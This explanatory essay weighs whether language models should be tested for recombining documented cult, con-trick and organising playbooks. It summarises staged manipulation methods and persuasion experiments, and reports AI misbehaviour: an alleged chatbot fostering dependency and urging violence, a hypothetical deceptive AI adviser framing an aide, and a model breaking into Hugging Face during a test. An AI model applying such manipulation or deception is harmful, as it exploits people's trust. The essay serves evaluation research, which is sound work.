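# Recombining historical persuasion playbooks as a capability to evaluate in language models

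## Documented methods of recruitment and fraud, and what it means to test a model on them

A playbook is a documented, staged method for winning a person's trust, commitment or money. Cults, confidence tricksters and political movements have all used such methods, and practitioners, former members, courts and scholars have written many of them down. Large language models are trained on much of this writing. A model that can explain one playbook may also be able to adapt it to a new setting or combine parts of several into a new plan. Researchers already measure how persuasive language models are in general. It is an open question whether they should test this narrower ability separately, and the answer depends partly on what has been documented.

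Observers and defectors wrote the best-known accounts of cults and confidence tricks, either to explain the methods or to warn people about them. Movements publish manuals for their own organisers.

### Cults

Lofland and Stark based their account of conversion in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) on participant observation in a small religious group on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. The group expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. The sociologists disguised its name, but according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* they were observing the beginnings of the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon.

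Many people heard the group's message and few joined. Lofland and Stark explained the difference with seven conditions, which they compared to a funnel, since each one narrows the pool of possible recruits. A full convert:

- had felt acute tension for a long time, usually over some frustrated ambition;
- tended to explain problems in religious terms, and knew little of psychiatric or political explanations;
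- had come to see himself or herself as a religious seeker;
- met the group at a turning point, such as a recent move, a business failure or the end of college;
- formed an emotional bond with a member, or already had one;
- had no close ties outside the group, or none that pulled the other way;
- spent time with members daily or even hourly.

The first six conditions were enough to make a person profess belief. The seventh produced what Lofland and Stark called a "deployable agent", who gave the group money, labour and all their spare time.

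The first four conditions concern the recruit's life before the group had any influence on it. Recruiters could not create these conditions, but they could look for people who met them, and they mostly did so by attending other religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers. The group itself provided companionship. Newcomers grew attached to members while they still doubted the doctrine, so conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Members then worked hardest at getting the half-convinced to move into their shared houses. One woman resisted for 11 months, but within two months of moving in she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

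By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts and had complete information on 15 of them. The model fitted all their data, but they had built it from these same people, so the fit does not test it independently. They warned that it might not generalise far. Breschel, in the same encyclopedia, reports that Lofland later said he had meant it only as an example of how to develop such a model for a particular movement. Other researchers applied it elsewhere anyway. In their critical reassessment, *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips still ranked it as the most prominent model of its kind.

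Other research examines what happens to people once they are under a group's control. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) studied the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform", which an American journalist had called "brainwashing", introducing the word. Lifton, a psychiatrist, worked in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with forty people, Chinese and Western, who had been through the programme. He used their experiences to develop eight criteria for judging any environment.

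The most basic method is milieu control, in which the group controls what a person sees, hears, reads and says, and tries to control even private thoughts. Mystical manipulation means that leaders arrange events to seem spontaneous. A demand for purity divides the world into good and evil, and a cult of confession requires people to confess, sometimes to offences they never committed. The doctrine becomes a "sacred science" that nobody may question, and loaded language reduces hard problems to stock phrases that stop further thought. Doctrine over person means that the teaching takes priority over a member's own experience. The dispensing of existence means that the group decides who has a right to exist.

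Lifton rejected the popular picture of brainwashing as an irresistible, magical technique, and he offered the criteria as a yardstick. In a 1989 preface, he recalled hearing that people were using the chapter to talk recruits out of cults, and later that cult leaders were studying it, ostensibly to distance their own groups from the patterns it described.

Hassan (2020), in *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, describes how Lifton's criteria helped him leave Moon's organisation in 1976. He had joined two years earlier, aged 19, soon after a girlfriend rejected him. Three women flirted with him, asked personal questions and hid that they belonged to a religious group. He converted within two weeks of indoctrination. His BITE model is named after control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion.

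*Undoing Undue Influence and the BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, a handout from Freedom of Mind, the centre Steven Hassan founded, contains a checklist of 50 numbered entries. Behaviour control runs from rules about clothing, diet and sleep to imprisonment and murder. Information control includes lying to members, keeping them from outside sources and having them spy on one another. Thought control includes loaded language and techniques for stopping doubts, and emotional control includes guilt, public confession and fear of the consequences of leaving. An army or a monastery would match several entries, so the handout adds the condition that the overall effect of the methods must be to promote dependency and obedience.

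Hassan wants expert witnesses to use the BITE model in court cases about undue influence, the legal term for exploiting a position of power over another person. In his survey of 1,044 people, answers to the BITE items were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum) and pointed to a single factor, which he named authoritarian control. This suggests that the four headings sort one broad pattern, but the survey cannot establish which of the practices made people stay.

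### Confidence tricks

Maurer, a linguist who studied the speech of criminals, wrote *The Big Con* (1940) after a confidence man looking through his files suggested the book, half as a joke. He gathered his material by talking to confidence men. He changed some names and left out details that might have damaged working swindlers or their prominent victims. His informants were successful and took professional pride in their work, so their accounts may overstate how smoothly the method ran.

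The "big con" of the early twentieth century had ten steps. The operators found and investigated a wealthy victim, or "mark", won his confidence and brought him to an accomplice, who showed him a dishonest way to make money and let him make some. The operators then worked out how much he would invest, sent him home to fetch it and took it from him in a "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office. Afterwards they got him quietly out of the way and forestalled legal action. The dishonesty of the offer protected the operators, because a victim who complained had to admit he had meant to cheat somebody. Confidence men and police officials agreed that about nine victims in ten never went to the police. Present-day romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds an online relationship before proposing an investment, follow a similar course.

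*On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes how con operators handled victims, or "marks", who would not accept their losses quietly. One member of the team stayed behind to console the mark and persuade him to accept the loss. Goffman, a sociologist, thought the missing money explained only part of the mark's anger. The mark has also come to believe that he is shrewd, and the swindle destroys that belief, so the "cooler" must offer him another way to see himself. Goffman's larger subject was how people adapt to failure. He found the same work in restaurants, where a hostess placates offended diners, in the complaint departments of shops, and in the tactful refusal of a marriage proposal.

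The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis wrote "How to Sell a Pseudoscience" (1995) as mock advice to someone promoting a bogus science, so that readers would recognise its nine tactics when they met them. The seller holds out a "phantom", a goal that only looks attainable. He obtains an early commitment, which people then justify to themselves, and builds up a leader who seems credible and sincere. He also founds a "granfalloon", the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's word for a group whose members take pride in a meaningless bond. Finally, the seller gets people to persuade themselves, uses vivid examples, frames the issue before discussion starts, appeals to rules of thumb, and attacks critics by innuendo.

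### Movements, and what the families share

Political movements and trade unions use staged methods openly. Organisers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing, a form of doorstep conversation, after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion and listens without judging it, and the two exchange stories from their own lives related to the issue. *No Shortcuts* (2016), by the American union organiser Jane McAlevey, describes how organisers look for workers whom their colleagues already trust, then ask for small public acts, such as signing a petition, to find out whether a workplace is ready to strike.

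Some students of fraud and coercion had noticed such resemblances. Maurer thought that the confidence man's methods differed from those of legitimate business only in degree, and Lifton compared thought reform with practices in his own culture. The common features look like this:

| | Cults | Confidence tricks | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting targets | Seekers at a turning point in life | Wealthy people willing to profit dishonestly | Persuadable voters; workers whom others trust |
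| Building trust | Friendship before belief | A show of integrity, then an early profit | Listening, shared stories, existing ties |
| Small commitments | A visit, then professed belief, then a move into the house | A first investment that pays | A petition before a strike |
| Isolation | Shared housing, control of information | Secrecy, because the scheme is illegal | Little; members stay among neighbours and colleagues |
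| Cost of leaving | Fear, shunning, loss of friends | Loss of money and self-respect | Usually low |

The families differ most in how they end. Once the operators of a confidence trick have the money, they want the victim gone, so the cooler makes it easier for him to walk away. A cult wants its members to stay, and leaving becomes harder with each outside friendship they lose.

Unlike a swindler, a deep canvasser can also state the purpose of the visit and still succeed. This difference matters because manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, rather than by giving reasons the person can inspect. Using stages does not by itself make a method manipulative, and an evaluator who looked only for stages would flag the union petition along with the swindle.

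### What a test would measure

Suppose a community choir asks a language model to help it recruit twenty new singers. Retrieval is stating or recognising a documented method from training, with no text supplied, such as describing how deep canvassers hold a conversation. Adaptation is fitting one documented method to a new setting or person, such as turning the canvassers' doorstep conversation into one for a street fair, about songs people remember from school. Recombination is joining parts of several documented methods into a coherent plan that no single source contains. The model might combine the street-fair conversation with the union organiser's search for people whom others trust, and ask newcomers to attend only one open rehearsal at first.

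Swindlers have recombined methods too. Maurer traced the big store to Ben Marks, who ran a card game on the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. Marks moved the game into a shop and displayed dollar bargains in the window, but never sold any of them. Later swindlers combined fake business premises with staged prize fights and, after 1900, with fake brokerage schemes. The parts were mostly familiar, but takings rose from five or ten dollars a bet to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a victim. This history suggests that combining methods matters. However, swindlers developed these combinations through more than thirty years of trial on real victims, and a model that writes a plan in one sitting has had no such practice.

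Recombination is hard to score because scholars have already combined much of the record. Hassan presents Lifton's criteria alongside the models of the researchers Edgar Schein and Margaret Singer, and a language model that repeats such a synthesis is only retrieving it. Methods can also conflict, so a plan that combined a cult's methods for keeping members with a swindler's methods for getting rid of victims quickly would make little sense, however many sources it drew on. The record is also less sequential than the word "playbook" suggests. Maurer gives an order of events, but Lifton's criteria, the BITE checklist and Pratkanis's tactics are lists of features, so a model that recites them has not yet planned anything.

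A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Refusal is a trained response in which the model declines a request it classifies as harmful. Red teaming means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model to find its weaknesses. A model that refuses to describe a swindle may still have learned how it works, so evaluators who want to measure knowledge have to distinguish refusal from ignorance.

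Knowing about persuasion is different from attempting it or succeeding at it. Propensity is how often a model attempts persuasion or uses a given tactic, whether or not it succeeds. Efficacy is how much the model changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group. A chatbot that urges every visitor to join a choir has a high propensity, but it has no efficacy if those visitors join no more often than similar people who never spoke to it. Uplift is how much more successful a person or model is with a given tool or piece of knowledge than without it. If a choir secretary recruits fifteen singers using the model's plan and would have recruited twelve without it, the uplift is three singers.

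There are three views on whether recombination deserves its own test. The first is that it does, because a general measure of persuasion can miss a model's ability to assemble a staged plan from the historical record. The second is that models persuade mainly by supplying information, so evaluators should concentrate on that and expect little from old techniques. The third is that the historical methods worked less well than their reputation suggests, and that even a model with full command of them would give its user little uplift. The views differ on four questions: whether models have the knowledge and can recombine it, whether they use it when researchers test them, whether staged methods work on people when a model applies them, and whether the available safeguards help. Those safeguards include refusal and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or cannot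 use, a chosen body of knowledge.

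## The case for testing this ability separately

Some methods of persuasion may work well only after long refinement, and a human persuader rarely has enough conversations to refine them. A recruiter who changes three things about an approach and then wins two more converts cannot tell which change helped, or whether any did. A system that talks with millions of people could find out, which is the first reason to test this ability separately.

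### Practice on millions of people

Suppose that 10% of people accept the choir's invitation to a rehearsal, and that a better wording would raise the figure to 13%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the choir secretary would have to try each wording on about 1,770 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At five conversations a day, that would take nearly two years. A method with five stages and three possible versions of each has 243 combinations. Trying every combination on 1,770 people would take about 430,000 conversations, or more than two centuries at that rate. A chatbot service that handles a million conversations a day could hold them all in under half a day, though its operator would still have to wait until the rehearsal to see who came.

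The stages of the documented methods mostly build on each other, and whether a request for money succeeds probably depends partly on what came before it. The secretary could manage with far fewer conversations if each stage worked independently.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) illustrate AI's advantage over human persuaders with a doctor who wants a patient to exercise more. Months may pass between appointments, but an AI system could check in as often as worked best, without tiring, and adjust its messages based on its experience with every other patient. It could also write many possible replies and send the one most likely to persuade, much as a politician chooses among speechwriters' drafts.

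This advantage belongs to whoever runs the service. A language model does not learn from its conversations unless someone records their outcomes and trains it on the results. But a chatbot company usually cannot see whether a user later joined a group or sent money to a stranger. Someone who downloads a model and asks it for a recruitment plan does not benefit from this kind of training.

Practice on simulated people may be a poor substitute for learning from real human behavior. Burtell and Woodside describe an agent that learned a version of the strategy game Diplomacy only by playing against itself. It did extremely badly alongside bots trained on human games, apparently because people do not play as it expected. Cicero, a later agent from Meta, predicted what human players intended and used those predictions to write its messages. It came first in an eight-game tournament against 21 people.

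The historical record could help fill this gap because it consists of methods that people have already tried on other people, and a system could start from those. But a company with enough real conversations and known outcomes might discover effective methods without using the record, and a test of historical recombination would not detect them.

### Time and trust

Staged methods also need time, and chatbots can spend a lot of time with people. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to a study by its developers, sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for a text conversation between two people. Users of Replika, another companion chatbot, began sharing intimate details of their lives relatively quickly. Burtell and Woodside feared that someone could later use such trust for a purpose such as advertising or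 politics. Replika had no long-term memory when they wrote, but many chatbots now do.

The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", and that people are wrong to imagine AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. He starts listening to the AI, and after months of good advice, it falsely tells him that a longtime aide is undermining him. His staff and the people who write the reports he reads rely on the same AI, so what looks like independent confirmation all comes from one source.

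The author assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying to deceive them. Even so, the author claims only that such an AI could convince most people of something slightly outside accepted opinion, but probably not that one plus one is three.

The story resembles the big con, in which the victim's first profit was real. But the adviser earns trust by being useful, and a model can be useful without knowing anything about swindling. So the author recommends that outside researchers test whether models tell the truth, and does not propose testing what they know about manipulation. The essay therefore supports long tests more strongly than it supports tests of recombination.

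### Why a few converts might be enough

Converts are hard to win because adults already have beliefs, families and friends, and many religions have grown more through births and conquest than by persuading strangers. People who worry about AI persuasion reply that a persuader can succeed despite failing often. The missionaries Lofland and Stark studied approached many people and kept the few who responded, and software could do the same at very low cost. Software could also work through a human leader. Some cult leaders and demagogues have gained great power over others with ordinary human abilities, so a machine would not need superhuman skill to do harm.

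The successes are a biased sample, though. Historians write about the leaders who gathered a following, and the people who tried similar methods and attracted nobody left few records. Societies also adapt as people learn to recognise an approach and warn one another about it. Persuasion may also have less room for improvement than a field such as mathematics, since people have been persuading and resisting each other throughout history. And some notorious leaders relied on more than words. Charles Manson, whose followers committed murders in California in 1969, also used drugs.

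Burtell and Woodside list further weaknesses of an AI persuader. It has no body, and people judge whom to trust partly by gesture and manner. Many people distrust new technology. People change their beliefs to fit in with those around them, but nobody knew in 2023 whether this happens in a private conversation with a machine. This last weakness looks the most serious for cult methods, which rely heavily on friendship and shared living.

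A model that advises a human recruiter avoids these problems. The recruiter can provide the physical presence, the friends and the shared house, while the model writes the plan. This is a reason to test the plans a model writes as well as the conversations it holds.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case has five premises, all of them empirical:

1. The record of recruitment and fraud is broad. The written accounts support this well.
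2. No human practitioner knows all of it. Nobody has surveyed practitioners, but this is very likely true. It may not matter much, since Maurer's swindlers took fortunes with a single method.
3. A language model can join parts of the record into a coherent plan. The argument depends most on this premise, and knowing the parts does not guarantee it. A coherent plan might also fail.
4. Long relationships give such a plan room to work. People do become attached to companion chatbots, but this does not show that anyone can steer the attachment according to a plan.
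5. Short persuasion tests would miss the ability. A method that spends its first month on friendship would score nothing in a ten-minute test, and the large experiments on political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used single conversations.

The argument that evaluators should test recombination separately also requires judging that the possible harm justifies the effort and expense of the test. That judgment depends partly on who would use the plans a model produces.

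### What extremist groups do with AI

Recruiters for violent groups have an obvious motive to use this ability. Natalia Gherman, who heads the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate, told the Council on 11 September 2026 that terrorist groups tailor their recruitment to the vulnerabilities of particular men and women. According to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026), she added that they look for young people on social media and gaming platforms, and that AI and automated content generation were advancing in speed, scale and precision.

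The directorate published a report on terrorist propaganda the same month. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), the report includes AI as one of several trends, alongside violent video games and the circulation of execution footage. The directorate also found that propagandists increasingly blend stories, symbols and grievances from different ideologies to reach more people. This blending recombines messages rather than methods, and Global Issues presents it as a separate trend from AI.

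Most documented uses of AI are of this sort. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that Islamic State's branch in Khorasan used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024. Other groups have used AI to make images and videos or to translate and repackage existing propaganda. Europol, the EU's police agency, has also noted experiments with synthetic audio and video and with multilingual messages, according to World Border Congress, a trade site.

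Lithuania's state security department (VSD) comes closest to describing a staged method. Its *Islamist terrorist organisations and their followers are targeting minors* reports that recruiters use AI to make violent content for young people, which circulates on TikTok and gaming platforms such as Roblox. The recruiters later invite those who show an interest into closed chat groups. AI has a role in the first stage, but the department does not suggest that AI designed the sequence.

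*Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the time between a person's recruitment and an attack has shortened over the past 25 years, and that AI could shorten it again. It concludes that governments should concentrate on limiting access to propaganda. Limiting access would do little against a recruiter who privately used a model to plan how to approach someone.

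A lawsuit in the United States alleges that a chatbot drove a man towards violence without any recruiter. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for travel planning and writing help. According to his family's suit, the chatbot told him it loved him, convinced him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him to Miami's airport on 29 September to carry out an attack. The attack did not happen, and he died by suicide soon afterwards. Google said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect.

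If the family is right, weeks of conversation had an effect that a ten-minute test would not have revealed. In their suit, they blame a design that kept the chatbot in character and encouraged emotional dependency. The case is therefore relevant to the danger of long relationships with chatbots, but it gives no reason to think that the chatbot assembled a plan from historical methods.

### How regulators and developers classify the risk

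Regulators and the largest developers mostly treat manipulation as one broad category. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four kinds of systemic risk for its signatories to assess, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers persuasion, deception and personal targeting that distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations.

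In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", meaning a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model would reach this level if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The definition refers to change "over the course of interactions", so it does not limit evaluators to one conversation. Like the EU's definition, it covers what a model could do to people but does not specify the methods.

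OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In December 2023, it made persuasion one of four risk categories it would track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, tracks three categories and leaves out persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The limits on campaigning would not cover a cult or a swindler, so in those cases OpenAI would have to rely on the Model Spec and its investigators.

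OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as its main examples. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing models beforehand.

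Its definition of systemic risk also emphasises very large harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most frauds and cults would fall far below that. One exception is Jonestown, the commune in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in 1978.

OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported two reasons, neither related to persuasion: OpenAI's Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

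Monitoring has an advantage over a short test because a company can observe a relationship on its own service for months. But the company cannot observe a model that runs on somebody's own computer. It can see a recruiter ask for a plan, but not what happens when the recruiter tries the plan on people face to face.

### Whether a general manipulation test is enough

One argument for a general test of efficacy is that it measures changes in people's beliefs or behaviour whatever their cause, so it will register the effect if a model combines old methods into something powerful. Google DeepMind has studied manipulation this way, with human participants. A separate test of plans might give a high score to an impressive document that would fail in practice. To build that test, researchers would also have to collect and rank harmful plans, which could help the people they want to stop.

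The argument holds only if the ability could show up in the general test. The test would have to last long enough for a staged method to reach its later stages, and include cases in which the model advises a person instead of speaking to the target. Evaluators would also have to ask the model to plan, because a model might have the ability but not use it unprompted. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do, and the general test's result should be read with the same caution.

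Such a test can only go so far ethically, since no review board would let researchers draw volunteers into a cult for six months to see whether the method worked. For the longest and most harmful methods, having experts score written plans may be the only measurement available before a model's release. Developers already accept indirect measures elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, uses "proxies" in its framework to judge whether a model has reached a new tier of risk.

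Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by using a harmless goal, such as recruiting singers for a choir. They could give several models a general manipulation test, ask each for a recruitment plan, and have volunteers carry out the plans for a few months. If the general scores already predicted which choirs grew, a separate test of recombination would add nothing. If two models had the same general score but the better-rated plan consistently recruited more singers, the separate test would be measuring something the general test missed.

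## The case that models persuade with information, not technique

If a model changes people's minds mainly by telling them things they did not know, its knowledge of old recruitment methods matters much less. Evaluators could then measure how many facts it supplies and how accurate they are, and a separate test of whether it can recombine those methods would add little. The best evidence for this view comes from two sets of experiments by Kobi Hackenburg, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, and colleagues. The experiments covered political persuasion and fundraising, not cults or fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about historical playbooks.

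Political scientists already disagreed about how much facts matter in persuasion. Some argue that people resist evidence that threatens their group, so a persuader does better to appeal to identity and values. Others have found that people of all parties shift their views towards new evidence by similar amounts.

### Eight ways to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. In each persuasive conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group mostly chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The study measured persuasion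 as the difference in points between the two groups' final ratings.

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the other seven added a strategy. The researchers also measured information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

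| Prompt | Strategy | Effect compared with the plain instruction, all experiments | Same, third experiment only | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts, studies and expert opinion, preferably new to the person | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Any mixture of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
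| Norms | Signs that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeals to the person's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Questions and listening first, evidence later | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Plain instruction | None | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy, though even deep canvassing moved opinion by roughly seven points. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points.

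### The Mega condition

The prompt that the researchers called "Mega" comes closest to a large test of recombination. It described the other strategies and told the model to mix and match the ones it believed were strongest. Mega beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points and came second overall, 0.92 points behind the information-only prompt, which told the model to use facts.

That gap varied across four sets of conversations. In two of them, Mega trailed the information prompt by 0.12 and 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. It trailed by 0.94 points in the third experiment and by 1.79 in a set where GPT-4o did all the persuading.

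The debate prompt also asked for a mixture, telling the model to combine some of 13 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to history and comparisons with other countries. So both prompts that asked for a mixture beat every prompt built on a single psychological technique, which is weak evidence that combining methods helps. But a model could have done well under Mega by using only the information strategy, and an average score cannot show whether it did.

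Mega also leaves out much of what recombination involves. The prompt supplied the strategies, so the model did not have to retrieve them. The conversations lasted a few minutes, which is too short for a method with separate stages. The researchers wanted the most persuasive conversation, not a new plan, so the task did not call for combining methods in a way that no single source contains.

### Imitation and feedback

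Hackenburg and colleagues also trained two Llama models to persuade by having them imitate about 9,000 conversations, selected because people had changed their minds more than their backgrounds and earlier opinions predicted. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

A reward model worked better. The researchers trained this second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the Llama models and made the smaller one, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points.

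The imitation training barely helped, though it was the part of these experiments most like learning a playbook from a written record. Models did benefit from writing many replies and sending the best one, which is the advantage Burtell and Woodside expected AI persuaders to have. This supports the argument about practice on large numbers of people better than the argument about historical knowledge.

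The reward model's results also challenge the information view. Using it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, or 15% of the actual gain. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to training. Still, the reward model probably favoured replies for something besides the number of claims, such as relevance.

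Tailoring the conversation to the person made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and political party. On average this added 0.43 points, which suggests that different people respond to much the same arguments, at least on policy questions and over a few minutes.

### Slowing the model down

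If models out-persuade people by supplying more facts than a person can, slowing them down should remove their advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

The study recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

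Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. Under them, it wrote about 55 words per reply, took about 92 seconds, and tied with the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

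The last experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised giving by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, although their firm had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity.

Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on each of seven techniques that might encourage giving. The gap was 10.3 points for information about what donations achieve, but it was larger for escalating commitment (12.6 points), which resembles the small early commitments found in many playbooks, and for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points). Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who felt convinced may have rated everything highly. But if the ratings are even partly right, a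 model instructed to use one kind of information was also using other techniques.

### How much the claim count explains

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the differences between prompts are real effects, but they did not assign the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or organise its case better, and either change could account for some of the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion in the 2025 experiments was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the interval was 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in those experiments, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

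In the third experiment, the Norms and Mega prompts differed in persuasiveness even though models made about 12 claims per conversation under both. Norms did 0.91 points worse than the plain instruction and Mega did 1.87 points better, a gap of 2.78 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the difference in their claim counts would account for only 0.13 points of that gap. The content of the claims may explain the rest, since the Norms prompt asked for statistics about local support and endorsements from community figures, while Mega allowed any kind of evidence.

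The speed limit also restricts more than information. A model with 55 words has less room for facts, but also for stories, reassurance or flattery. Participants' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell most, by about 11.8 points each, but ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation also fell by more than six points each.

The coached debaters reached the same result as the slowed AI with far fewer claims. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. The debaters must have made more persuasive claims or persuaded people in some other way.

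The AI in the three opinion experiments of 2026 always used the information prompt, because that prompt had done best the year before. The experiments therefore show that AI using an information strategy beats human experts, but they do not compare it with other AI strategies. The human conversations offer a rough comparison. In 71% of them, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those led by information.

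Even a model with no assigned strategy may use social technique. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the person, often in an opening like the paper's title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed the poster's mind. In a direct comparison with human comments, crowdworkers judged the models' replies more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases.

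This study measured what onlookers thought, not whether anyone changed their mind, and its models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) are long out of date. But it suggests that models still used technique when given the plain instruction. Ordinary post-training may already have taught them to sound understanding, so a prompt asking for more of it would add little.

### Information as a technique

The information in these experiments was also often inaccurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% of the time under the others. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims.

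Participants in the 2026 experiments could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether they thought their partner had lied, and they were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot when the claims were false as when they were true.

Someone who receives 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes cannot check many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and that long, rapid messages may give them less chance to think of objections. If so, flooding someone with claims is itself a technique, though it features little in the historical playbooks. An evaluator who accepted the view that models persuade with information would still have to test for this technique.

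### What the experiments left out

None of the eight strategies came from a cult or a fraud. Only deep canvassing closely resembles one of the documented methods, and the models used a limited version of it. Human canvassers exchange stories from their own lives, which a model does not have. Canvassers can also be open about their purpose, whereas the models were prompted to conceal theirs.

According to GPT-4o's grades of 1,000 of the conversations, the models mostly followed the strategy in their prompt, but no human checked those grades. Hackenburg and colleagues say the psychological strategies did worse as these models carried them out, not that the strategies are weak in general. People may respond less to being listened to when they think the listener is a machine.

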